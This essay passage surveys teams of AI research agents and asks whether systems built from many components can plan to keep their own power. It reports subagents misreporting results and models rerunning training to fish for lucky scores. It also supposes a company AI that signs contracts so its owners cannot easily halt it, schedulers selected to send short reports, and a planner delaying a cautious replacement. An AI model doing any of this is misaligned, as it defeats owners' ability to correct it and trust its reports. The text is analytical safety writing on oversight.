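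The researchers also had teams of eleven or twelve agents write consulting proposals for clients ranging from a car factory that had to manage its waste to a predatory lender. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored lower on ethics than a single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single agent's. The gaps were smaller for most other models. All of the study's teams used Claude. The two programming jobs forced a conflict between safety and business, so the problem may be smaller in ordinary projects.

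The owners' ability to replace the lighting company's management could get lost in the same way. A worker that signs contracts with Japanese suppliers has no reason to consider how they affect the owners' control, and neither does a worker that checks the contracts for errors. This also gives some support to the reply from decomposition, because no worker has the subtask of keeping the AI system in power either. But the remedy in the sepsis experiment was an agent that looked at the whole program and could overrule the other coders. That agent needed to understand only the program and its purpose, while one that protected the owners' control would need a strategic model.

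## Research programs run by teams of AI agents

A research program has an open-ended goal because nobody can list the useful experiments before the first results arrive. It should still be easier to split up than the work of running a shop in one respect, because an equation doesn't react to attempts to solve it, while rivals, suppliers and owners react to what a company does. AI companies have built several teams of research agents since 2025, and some of them have done far better than the shopkeepers. What we can learn from them about strategic models depends on who chose the question, where the team kept its global plan, what each agent saw and who judged the result.

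### A lead agent and its searchers

Anthropic's June 2025 post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a team of AI agents that answers questions by searching the web. The lighting company's owners could ask it, for example, who sells bicycle lights in Japan.

1. A lead agent reads the question, decides on an approach and saves its plan in a memory outside the conversation.
2. It starts several subagents and gives each one part of the question, such as online shops or department stores.
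3. Each subagent searches separately and sees only its own instructions and results. It sends back a condensed version of what it found.
4. The lead agent combines the answers and starts more subagents if something is missing.
5. A citation agent matches the claims in the final report to their sources.

The user chooses the question and judges the answer, and the lead agent holds the global plan. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 stock index. This question splits almost perfectly into separate subtasks because one company's directors don't depend on another's. The team could also use much more computation than the single agent. Kim and colleagues removed that advantage from their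 comparison of team structures.

Much newer models have replaced both of Anthropic's, and delegation is now a standard option. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) got a team of agents from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by setting its reasoning level to "ultra".

### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes a supervisor agent that directs several specialized ones.

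1. A scientist supplies a research goal, such as finding an existing drug that might work against a form of leukemia.
2. Some agents generate hypotheses and others criticize them.
3. The hypotheses compete in pairs, and a ranking agent decides which of the two is better.
4. An evolution agent refines the hypotheses at the top of the ranking, and the new versions enter the tournament.
5. From time to time, the supervisor calculates statistics on the state of the work and uses them to decide which agents to run next.
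6. An agent combines the best hypotheses and their reviews into an overview for the scientist.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess players also use. If two hypotheses have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the expected chance that the first one wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)).

A lead of 200 points therefore means a 76% chance of winning. The supervisor can use these ratings to direct the search with little knowledge of leukemia, much as the coordinator that announced a price for engineer-hours needed little knowledge of lights. But the ratings reflect only the ranking agent's preferences, so a persuasive but wrong hypothesis can rank highest.

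As a final check, scientists tested some of the system's drug candidates for acute myeloid leukemia on cells in the laboratory. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that successful tests of this kind show only that the system, with expert guidance, produced candidates that laboratory results supported. They don't show how often the system's proposals fail overall.

Google has since built more general teams of agents, called Teamwork, that criticize and revise each other's work for hours or days. Google (2026) announced in August that these agents had solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science using Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of its cheaper models.

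### A record that every agent can use

The third design keeps the plan in a shared record. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that receives a dataset and a broad objective from a scientist and works for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, some agents analyze the data while others search the literature. They write their findings into a structured record, which the system uses to choose the next cycle's tasks. At the end it writes a report in which every statement cites code or a paper. An average run involves about 200 agent tasks, 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. No single agent could read all of this, so the agents rely on the record to connect a result from the second hour with one from the tenth.

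Independent scientists checked 102 statements from Kosmos's reports and found 79.4% of them accurate. The rate was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for statements based on the literature, but only 57.9% for statements that interpreted or combined results. The workers' individual results were therefore more reliable than the system's synthesis of them, as with OpenAI's book summaries. Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that a 20-cycle run did about six months of their own work. This rough guess doesn't subtract the time they would need to find the one in five statements that are wrong.

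Later systems check what goes into the record. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes *Danus*, a mathematics system in which parallel workers share a graph of facts and a separate model reviews each entry. *Ansatz* stores plans and counterexamples alongside the facts, so the record can include a global plan. According to *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), agents in *Station* choose their own directions and publish an internal literature for later generations of agents to extend.

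### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest publicly described effort is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

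OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on September 1 the company's staff heard a rumor that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Two of the four versions of the official Navier–Stokes problem require a proof that flows stay smooth, and the other two require a proof that they can break down. The staff gave different versions to different groups of agents. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group.

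The staff had also assigned some problems they expected to be easier. Nearly 100 agents solved one of them, a similar question about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising prize problem, so they moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the new proof. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from every group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the solution had received one of these prompts.

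That group had about 10,000 agents working at once and produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. That is roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so the agents evidently did most of their thinking between messages. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

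People therefore made the top-level decisions in the global plan. They chose the problems, separated the four versions, and decided when to put everything into one of them. That last decision resembles the lighting company's choice to give all 80 engineer-hours to the Japanese light. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how the 10,000 agents divided the proof among themselves or whether one of them led the others. The account is good evidence that thousands of agents can work on one problem under light human direction, but it doesn't show how much of the plan any one agent held.

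### A scheduler with no opinions about mathematics

More is publicly known about how Cogentic, the Google system that proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in December 2026, divides its work. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this fails in many larger number systems. Mathematicians measure the failure with a finite group called the class group. Its 5-torsion consists of the elements that give the identity when five copies are added together. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that the average size of the 5-torsion is exactly 2 across the imaginary quadratic fields, a large family of number systems.

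新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the system works.

1. A scheduler splits the problem into several directions.
2. Independent provers explore the directions in parallel and write draft proofs.
3. One set of reviewers goes through each draft. Another set compares the drafts with one another to find blind spots that they share. Both sets assume that every step is wrong and every citation false until they have strict proof otherwise.
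4. If a draft fails, the system saves any intermediate results that survive a second check in a permanent ledger, along with the dead ends.
5. The scheduler uses this record to plan the next round.

The scheduler and an adviser agent that reviews the logs are not allowed to hold mathematical views. They can't guess the answer or favor a route, and they only allocate effort and look for gaps. A coordinator can't know much less than this. The mathematical content of the plan is in the ledger and the drafts.

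Some of the most important splitting was mathematical. Earlier attempts had failed on a condition of degree five, 5*x* = 0. Cogentic introduced a second element *y* and replaced the condition with two simpler ones, 2*x* = *y* and 2*y* = −*x*, which together give 4*x* = −*x* and so 5*x* = 0. A scheduler without mathematical views could not have suggested this. A prover had to understand the problem well enough to see that it could be split there, like the puzzle player who realized that a solution needed a test for primes.

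The best previous upper bound on the average, which had stood since 2000, grew roughly as the fourth root of the size of the fields. Cogentic first reduced it to a power of a logarithm and then to a constant. The research team pushed it toward the exact value, and it reached 2. 新智元 reports that Cogentic then wrote the main theorems in Lean and that they passed the computer check.

Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) says Cogentic made the discovery under the guidance of Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at DeepMind and Concordia University. But according to 新智元, Pagano understood the central idea only after Cogentic had finished the proof. He then generalized the method to every odd prime and gave it back to the agents, which used it to prove further results. His guidance seems to have been mostly in choosing what to attempt next. A week earlier, Cogentic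 had produced six papers with no human input after the initial prompt, according to *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026).

### Two papers that the experts rejected

In mathematics, a computer can check the final answer. Kirgis and colleagues chose questions that have no such check. They took the questions from two unpublished machine learning papers, so the agents could not have memorized the answers or found them online. They then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a prediction model started from.

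In each run, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 coordinated subagents, ran experiments on rented processors and sent its drafts to AI reviewers. It had 120 hours, and the researchers later added 24.

| | Personas | Changes in tables |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's score, from 1 to 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of token budget used | Just over a third | About 40% |
| Search for an approach | Planned 42 hours, stopped after 5 | Rejected six approaches in 14 hours |
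| References (original paper) | 16 (52) | 36 (69) |

Dividing the work among agents was not the main problem. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that crashed. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Subagents misreported results five times, and the coordinating agent, which had been told to check their work, caught all five errors.

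The agents were much weaker at directing the projects. The experts found their first hypotheses reasonable, but each agent began with its most ambitious idea, tested it on too little data, and dropped it for something less interesting. Either agent could have started again with subagents that had seen none of the failed attempts, but they rarely did this, even though they regularly used subagents for other jobs.

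The team also showed poor judgment. A reviewing subagent, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same objections as the experts did later, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They had evidence that their approach was failing, but none of them gave it enough weight to change the plan.

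A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults, although it used better data. That agent spent its $3,000 token budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. The agents also had to submit something, which may have made them more likely to report that no solution existed.

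### Inventing a training method

In a narrower test, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked models to devise a new method for training a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It judged the results against a recent method developed by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

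GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. With normally distributed noise, the best of ten runs of a useless method scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above that method's mean. The models' reasoning showed that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

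Newer models knew of the human method from training but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of it and got the highest score of any model. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. So a lack of ideas can't fully explain the shortfall. A bad division into subtasks imposed from outside can't fully explain it either, because Epoch AI set the whole project as one task.

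Both tests suggest that the teams are weaker at direction and judgment than at dividing the work. The mathematical teams had a great advantage because a proof checker shows definitively whether a step is right, like the click of the faulty lock in Simon's example. Fifteen rejections from a reviewer don't show which assumption to give up. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tries to separate weak direction from weak execution by having a scientist supply the direction, so that a poor result must come from the execution. This conclusion may soon change. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that the length of the software tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, and that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

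### Where research begins to depend on other people

All of these programs needed a global plan, but the agents had little use for a model of power in the research. An agent working on Navier–Stokes had to know which approaches had failed, but it didn't need to know who could take away its computers. This supports the reply from decomposition better than the AI-run shops do, because the work was far harder and the agents did it well. The point holds even when a result matters to powerful people. One of Cogentic's six papers gives a faster provable method for factoring large numbers, and much encryption relies on that problem being hard. The method isn't a practical threat to encryption. One that was would greatly interest governments, but the agents could look for it without modeling any government.

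The agents could ignore questions of power because people had handled them. OpenAI's staff acted on a rumor about what others had achieved and committed millions of dollars' worth of computing to one problem. When they had the proof, they contacted Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, whose work had prompted the rumor. They offered to release the results together and recognize the pair's priority, but a dispute over credit followed anyway. Whoever makes such decisions needs a picture of what rivals have, what they want and how they will react.

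A research program doesn't need a global strategic model just because it needs resources. The agents in the Kirgis experiment rented processors from companies that rent them to anyone who pays, so they needed only a budget. A program needs the model when someone can refuse its requests and the decision depends on what they think of the program. Suppose the lighting company starts a research program on longer-lasting batteries. Its agents can compare materials for months with only a global plan. Then they need a test chamber that another division is using, a permit to ship experimental cells, and data from a university that distrusts the company. Now they have to predict who might say no, what would change their minds, and what the program could still do without them. Drexler's medical research services would face the same difficulty with funders and regulators.

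The company could again leave these negotiations to people. But a research agent has some use for knowing its own position even before it has to persuade anyone. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could check their money, computing and time at any moment, but still left more than half of their token budgets unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. The agents would probably have done better research with a clearer idea of what their resources could achieve, so developers have a reason to train agents to judge this.

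The agents got the extra 24 hours in a similar way. They had ended their reports with a list of what they would do with more time, and the researchers granted it because they wanted to see the best the agents could do. Nothing suggests that the agents wrote those lists to get an extension. But an agent trained on many such projects could learn that listing promising next steps brings more time, and so learn something about the people who control its resources.

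## Whether strategic awareness returns in the whole system

Suppose the lighting company's designers find every agent that has learned how to get more time or money from its supervisors, and rebuild the company so that no worker or coordinator plans with that knowledge. The company as a whole may still plan with it, because one component can hold the knowledge while another makes the choices.

### A chief executive in four parts

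Carlsmith gives a toy example of an AI system that does a chief executive's long-term planning. Four components share the job.

1. A forecaster predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings.
2. A generator writes plans for which the forecaster predicts high earnings.
3. An approval predictor estimates whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical.
4. An assigner breaks the chosen plan into subtasks and gives them to other systems.

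None of these components needs to have higher earnings as its goal. The forecaster, for instance, only has to be accurate. Carlsmith says that together they still plan agentically and with strategic awareness. They do so because the designers built the system for that job. A system made of parts that don't plan still meets Carlsmith's definitions if the whole resembles a person who uses a model of the world to choose actions for their results, closely enough that the same predictions work for both.

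Suppose the generator writes two versions of a plan to enter Japan. Either version earns 7 million if the company completes it and 2 million if the owners halt it. In one version a person signs every supplier contract, and the forecaster puts the chance of a halt at 40%. In the other, the system signs the contracts itself, which makes it awkward for the owners to step in, and the chance falls to 10%. The forecasts are

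0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.0 million with a person signing, and

0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.5 million with the system signing.

The company picks the plan with the higher forecast. The approval predictor may well pass it, since managers sign contracts all the time, and the assigner then has other systems draft them.

To make these forecasts, the forecaster has to represent what the owners can stop and what would make stopping it harder. But it doesn't use that model to plan, and it isn't biased toward reporting 6.5 over 5.0. The rule that picks the higher number contains nothing about owners. Strategic awareness requires using a model of power to choose a plan, and only the combination does that. A designer who inspected the components one at a time would therefore not find a strategically aware planner.

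The designers could remove the effect by giving the forecaster no information about the owners' power to halt plans. It would then rate both versions at 7 million. This would make the forecasts only slightly less accurate if the owners rarely step in. But if they halt four plans in ten, the forecasts will be badly wrong, and the company will keep starting projects that its owners won't let it finish.

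### Rational parts without a single goal

*Reframing Superintelligence* seems to argue the opposite. Many discussions of AI safety assume that a system of rational agents must act as one powerful agent, and Drexler calls the case for this "extraordinarily weak". In economics, an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Drexler points out that these conditions are very easy to meet. Even an agent that acts only once meets them, so a rational component needn't have any broad ambition. There is also no standard way to combine several agents' utility functions into one.

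The lighting company can illustrate this. Suppose three components rank three projects, and the company chooses between any two projects by majority vote.

| Component | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Enter Japan | Cheaper factory | New battery |
| Finance | Cheaper factory | New battery | Enter Japan |
| Design | New battery | Enter Japan | Cheaper factory |

Japan beats the factory by two votes to one, the factory beats the battery, and the battery beats Japan. Each component is consistent, but no utility function fits the company's choices, because it would have to rank Japan above the factory, the factory above the battery, and the battery above Japan.

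Drexler is right about this, but strategic awareness doesn't require a utility function. Carlsmith explicitly does not assume that a planner maximizes expected utility, or that its objectives are simple, long-term or the same in all circumstances. Suppose each of the three projects comes in two versions, one that the owners can easily halt and one that is hard to halt. If every component predicts a better score for the version that is hard to halt, all three components will vote for it whichever project is discussed, and the company would become steadily harder to stop even if it kept reversing its decisions about Japan.

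Drexler denies that the whole system must have one overall goal, while Carlsmith's claim is about the model the system uses to plan, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Drexler even grants that services could be combined to implement a complex agent, up to a unitary AGI.

Inconsistency offers some protection, since a company that reverses itself every quarter may be unable to carry through a long campaign for control. The competition and criticism among components that Drexler recommends can also help, but the protection a critic provides depends on what the designers ask it to look for. A critic that looks for threats to the owners' control would object to the version that is hard to halt, while one that looks only for threats to profit would support it.

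### A view that most members reject

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on an account developed with Philip Pettit, in which corporations, courts and states can be agents in their own right. On this account, an agent must represent how things are, represent how it would like them to be, and be able to act on both. List suggests that group agents can count as a special case of artificial intelligence.

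Many groups don't qualify as agents. When workers go on strike, for example, List thinks only the individual workers are agents, even though they act together. But a group whose members disagree deeply can still qualify, as long as social scientists can't explain what it does without treating it as an agent. A company that maximizes profit may fit economists' model of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does.

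A standard example from this literature shows how a group's view can differ from its members' views. Suppose the lighting company has a general rule that if something seriously threatens its five-year plan, and an affordable step would reduce the threat, the company should take that step. The rule covers late ships and price wars, and nobody wrote it with the owners in mind. Three components vote on whether a change of management is a serious threat and whether a ten-year supplier contract would reduce it.

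| Component | Is a change of management a serious threat? | Would the contract reduce the threat? | Should the company sign for this reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finance | Yes | No | No |
| Legal | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The rule uses the majority's answers to the first two questions, so the company signs the contract. It has acted to keep its management in place, based on reasoning that two of its three components reject. A direct vote on the last question would have stopped the contract, but the company would then have accepted both premises and rejected the conclusion that follows from them.

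With a third premise, the group can reach a conclusion that no member's own answers support. Suppose the rule also requires the supplier to be willing to agree to the contract. If each component finds a different two of the three conditions met, every condition gets two votes out of three. The company then signs, although every component finds one condition unmet.

If an auditor interviewed the components separately, most or all of them would accurately report that they saw no case for the contract. But the components did supply the premises, and at least one premise is clearly about power. The example shows that a strategic conclusion can belong to the group alone, but not that a strategic model can come from components with no strategic knowledge. Showing that would take an example more like combining the notes of sales, finance and regulatory components that each know one fact.

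Philosophers dispute whether groups exist in the sense List and Pettit intend. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts their account with Michael Tomasello's evolutionary research on how individuals came to synchronize their intentions. The argument about AI does not depend on resolving this dispute. List discusses Daniel Dennett's test, under which something is an intentional agent if treating it as one predicts its behavior well. Carlsmith's standard is similar. If assuming that the company protects its own position predicts its contracts better than any other assumption, the owners should assume it, whether or not the company really believes anything.

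### Changing a fact about power

Good predictions of past behavior could still be a coincidence, so it would be better to run an experiment. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In their simplest example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It reaches the square it heads for 75% of the time and slips to the other one 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that heads right gets it with probability

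0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it heads left. If someone moved the cheese so that it was usually on the left, and the mouse learned of this, it would head left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Together with Carlsmith's two test questions, about computing power and shutdown, this definition suggests a way to test the lighting company as a whole.

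1. Copy the entire company, including its shared records, into a simulated market.
2. Create two versions that differ in what the company's actions do to its power. In one, contracts that the system signs lapse if the owners replace it. In the other, they pass to the new management.
3. Put the difference where the company would normally find it, such as in the standard terms of a contract.
4. Run each version many times and compare how often the company chooses to sign contracts itself.
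5. Repeat the comparison with a change that has nothing to do with power, such as the currency of the contracts.

For the chief executive in four parts, if the contracts lapse when the system is replaced, signing them makes it harder to replace, and the forecast is 6.5 million with signing and 5.0 million without. If the contracts pass to the new management, the chance of a halt is 40% and the forecast is 5.0 million whether or not they are signed, so the preference for signing should disappear. Changing the currency should not remove that preference.

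Kenton and colleagues also describe how to tell whether a system responds to something for its own sake or only because of what it leads to. The experimenter breaks the link between the thing and its result, then sees whether the system still responds. In the simulated market, the testers could arrange for any new management to carry out the same plan equally well. If the company then stops trying to avoid replacement, staying in place was only a means to profit, but if it still tries, staying in place has become something like a goal. The argument for catastrophic risk requires only self-protection as a means, because a system that protects itself for the sake of profit is still hard to stop.

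*Discovering Agents* gives an example that shows why the whole system needs its own test. In a common design called actor-critic, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. Much like the generator and the forecaster, the actor just follows the critic's predictions, and the critic just tries to match them to the actual rewards. Kenton and colleagues say a correct diagram of this system has two agents, and what matters is their joint influence. A coarser diagram that treats the pair as one agent is also correct, and it directly shows the incentive to influence the reward. A diagram with the critic as the only agent may seem reasonable, but they say it wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward.

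Another example is an agent whose decisions a human can override. Such an agent generally does worse if it ignores what it knows about the override process, so the method detects that its choices depend on that process. The contract experiment tests for the same kind of dependence in a company.

Kenton and colleagues note that the level of detail in a model may affect whether their method finds an agent. If testers record prices and stock levels but not which people can halt a plan, they won't see any response to power. The method also wrongly merges agents that share a goal. In one example it treats a robot and the human it assists as a single agent, and it could do the same to the lighting company and owners who want the same profit.

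If changing the contract terms affected the company's behavior in a way that changing the currency didn't, that would be strong evidence of strategic awareness. Finding no such effect would be much weaker evidence against it, because the company may not have read the terms, may have recognized that it was in a simulation, or may behave in ways that depend on some other fact the testers didn't change.

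### Measuring what a group knows jointly

The contract experiment can show that the whole responds to power, but not whether one component is responsible. The concept of synergy from information theory offers a way to find out. Several sources have synergy if together they provide information that none of them provides alone. Suppose two components each send a 0 or a 1 at random, and the company expands exactly when the two numbers differ. Both numbers together determine whether the company will expand, but either one alone gives no information about it.

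Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of language models playing a guessing game. In the main experiments, ten copies of GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents couldn't see each other's guesses and didn't know how many others there were. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If every agent reacts to "too high" in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so the agents need to react differently from one another.

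One of Riedl's measures compares how well the group's current error predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses predict it:

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

Here *V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t*, *X*ₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s guess adjusted for an equal share of the target, and *I* is how much information one quantity gives about another. A positive *S* means that the group's error predicts more than the sum of what each guess predicts separately.

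Riedl found signs of synergy under all three kinds of instructions. Groups with plain instructions had strong synergy over time but little useful coordination. When Riedl gave each agent a persona with a name, occupation and personality, the agents developed stable differences. They made contributions that complemented each other and served the goal only when the prompt also told them to think about what other agents might do. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) concludes from Riedl's experiment that coordination needs a balance between differences among the agents and integration of their behavior.

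A group of language models can therefore have an organization that no member has described to another, and one line in a prompt can strengthen it. But the game contains no rivals or owners, and Riedl did not try to show that a group plays it better than one agent. The measure can also miss synergy, because *S* may be negative when the agents' guesses repeat the same information.

Testers could apply similar measures to the lighting company, replacing the group's error with the company's dependence on the owners. If one component's messages predict most of the change in that dependence, the designers know which component to restrict. If predicting the change requires several components' messages together, restricting any one of those components may have little effect.

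### How a system can gain power without planning to

The four-part chief executive plans strategically because its designers wanted a planner. Carlsmith thinks modular systems could also interact in complicated ways and behave like agents when nobody intended it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler expects unintended and harmful interactions among services to be routine, and acknowledges that the conditions for avoiding "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors" need further study. He recommends studying the problem both as engineering and with theories about agents.

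#### Messages that spread because they persuade

Wentworth worries about one such interaction in trees of workers such as HCH. A worker far down the tree ignores its question and writes that whoever asked the original question urgently needs to know something. If the message is persuasive enough, each worker above passes it up the tree.

Suppose a tree has a million workers at the bottom, and one in 10,000 of them writes a message like this. That makes 100 messages, each of which has to get past three readers to affect the final answer. An ordinary message has a 5% chance of getting past each reader, so its chance of getting past all three is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. An unusually persuasive one has a 50% chance with each reader, or 1 in 8 overall. If eight of the messages are that persuasive, one of them will get through on average.

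Every worker in this example may be honest and do its best. But the tree selects messages for how persuasive they are, and some of those it selects may recommend a larger budget or fewer checks. The tree would then push for more power even though no worker planned this. Experiments would weaken the selection wherever workers can run them, because testing a battery exposes a false claim about it, but a claim that the system needs more independence is much harder to test.

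#### Companies that grow because they are fast

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch described a larger version called the production web. In it, companies automate their management because automated companies make deals faster. They come to trade mostly with each other, in areas such as materials, construction and utilities, and companies that still wait for human managers fall behind. By the time people realize that this economy isn't serving them, they depend on it too much to shut it down, and it keeps using up resources they need to survive.

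Individual companies in the web may well plan strategically against their rivals. But competition produces the growth of the web and the loss of human control without any company having to plan either.

#### Telling selection from planning

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler calls tendencies of this kind "tropisms", a word biologists use for a plant's growth toward light. For example, software that provides a valuable service survives because people don't scrap it, and AI systems acquire resources when customers pay for what they do. The global economy as a whole therefore tends toward survival, better technology and more resources. Drexler thinks describing this as a will can be useful, but inferring that the economy plans like an agent would be a mistake.

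The lighting company could become harder to oversee in the same way. Suppose it runs many copies of its scheduler, and 10% of them send the owners short reports while the rest send long ones. The owners find more to object to in long reports. Each quarter they switch off 30% of the copies that send long reports and 10% of those that send short ones, and the company fills the gaps with copies of the survivors. The ratio of short-report copies to long-report copies starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 0.9/0.7 each quarter, so after *n* quarters it is

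(1/9) × (9/7)ⁿ.

After five years, about 94% of the schedulers send short reports. The owners now know much less about the company, although no scheduler represents how report length affects what the owners know.

Selection and planning would respond differently to a change in the facts. Suppose the owners announce that they will now examine short reports most closely, and the switch-off rates for schedulers that send short and long reports are swapped. A planner with a strategic model could start sending long reports the next day. The selected schedulers would keep sending short ones, and their share would fall below half only after twelve quarters of switching off.

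Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about thermostats. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat wouldn't adapt, so it isn't an agent under their definition. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The schedulers and the owners who keep switching them off also adapt together, though slowly, so an experiment might reveal an agent if it lasts several years but not if it lasts a day.

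Slow adaptation makes this kind of power less dangerous in one respect. Carlsmith argues that harm is easier to limit when a system doesn't seek power, because it won't try to keep its power when people move to stop it. The schedulers can't prepare for a shutdown that has never happened. But selection may preserve the systems that people find hardest to stop, for whatever reason. Carlsmith compares power-seeking AI to pathogens and computer viruses. These lack intelligence, but they are a closer match than a leaking reactor because they spread.

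#### A network that nobody designed

Tomašev and colleagues consider what they call patchwork AGI, in which a group of agents has general intelligence although no single agent does. This could happen gradually as agents with new skills join a network, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better way of assigning tasks. It might not need a coordinator, since agents could buy skills from each other. They warn that people may not recognize such a system immediately, and suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do and watching for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily.

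These signs would reveal broad ability rather than strategic awareness. The contract experiment is also hard to run on a network like this. Testers can copy one company into a simulation, but they can't easily copy an open market whose agents belong to thousands of owners. They would also first have to decide which agents counted as part of the system.

### What decomposition still changes

Even if a decomposed system is strategically aware as a whole, overseers can see more of its planning than they could of a single model's. In the chief executive in four parts, plans pass between components as text, and the company can store all of them, including the rejected ones. If the system keeps choosing plans that weaken the owners' control, someone who compares a few hundred chosen and rejected plans should notice. Tomašev and colleagues think a system of many agents may be easier to govern than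 a single AGI because overseers can regulate visible interactions rather than a hidden process of thought.

However, the reasons for a choice may never appear in a message. The forecaster sends the number 6.5 but not its estimate that the owners would find it awkward to step in. When the components voted on the supplier contract, none had to write down the company's conclusion. Some systems coordinate without any messages. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by watching the market.

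The designers could require the forecaster to list the assumptions that most affect each forecast, then change those assumptions and check that the forecast changes as expected. *Reframing Superintelligence* points to withholding information as a stronger control, because a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages. But the forecasts would be worse without information about the owners.

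Decomposition also leaves places where people can step in. A person could replace the approval predictor, or read each plan before it reaches the assigner. Carlsmith thinks such roles could be a useful check, but adds that if the person's work doesn't meaningfully constrain the whole system, it may not matter whether a human or an AI does it. If the generator produces 2,000 plans a day, a reviewer working eight hours has about 14 seconds for each. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate its human reviewers. They also describe groups in which people do only narrow, specialized tasks while AI agents set the objectives.

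Whoever decides what the forecaster must estimate affects every later plan, so that person may have much more influence than someone who approves individual contracts.

The last difference is in how the system responds when its owners try to change it. A single agent with a five-year goal has a reason to resist replacement, but a forecaster with a bounded task has no such reason once it has delivered its last forecast. *Reframing Superintelligence* adds that components will find it hard to collude against their overseers if there are many of them, they have different knowledge and objectives, they keep no memory of earlier dealings, and a single defector can spoil the scheme. Components that are fixed functions can't negotiate at all.

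But the plan that made the lighting company harder to halt came from accurate profit forecasts and a rule that picked the plan with the highest one. It didn't depend on collusion or on any component's interest in survival. If installing a more cautious forecaster would lower expected profit, the generator could write a plan that delays the installation, and the assigner would distribute that work like any other. Many current teams also meet Drexler's conditions for easy collusion, because their members are copies of one model that work together repeatedly and read the same records.

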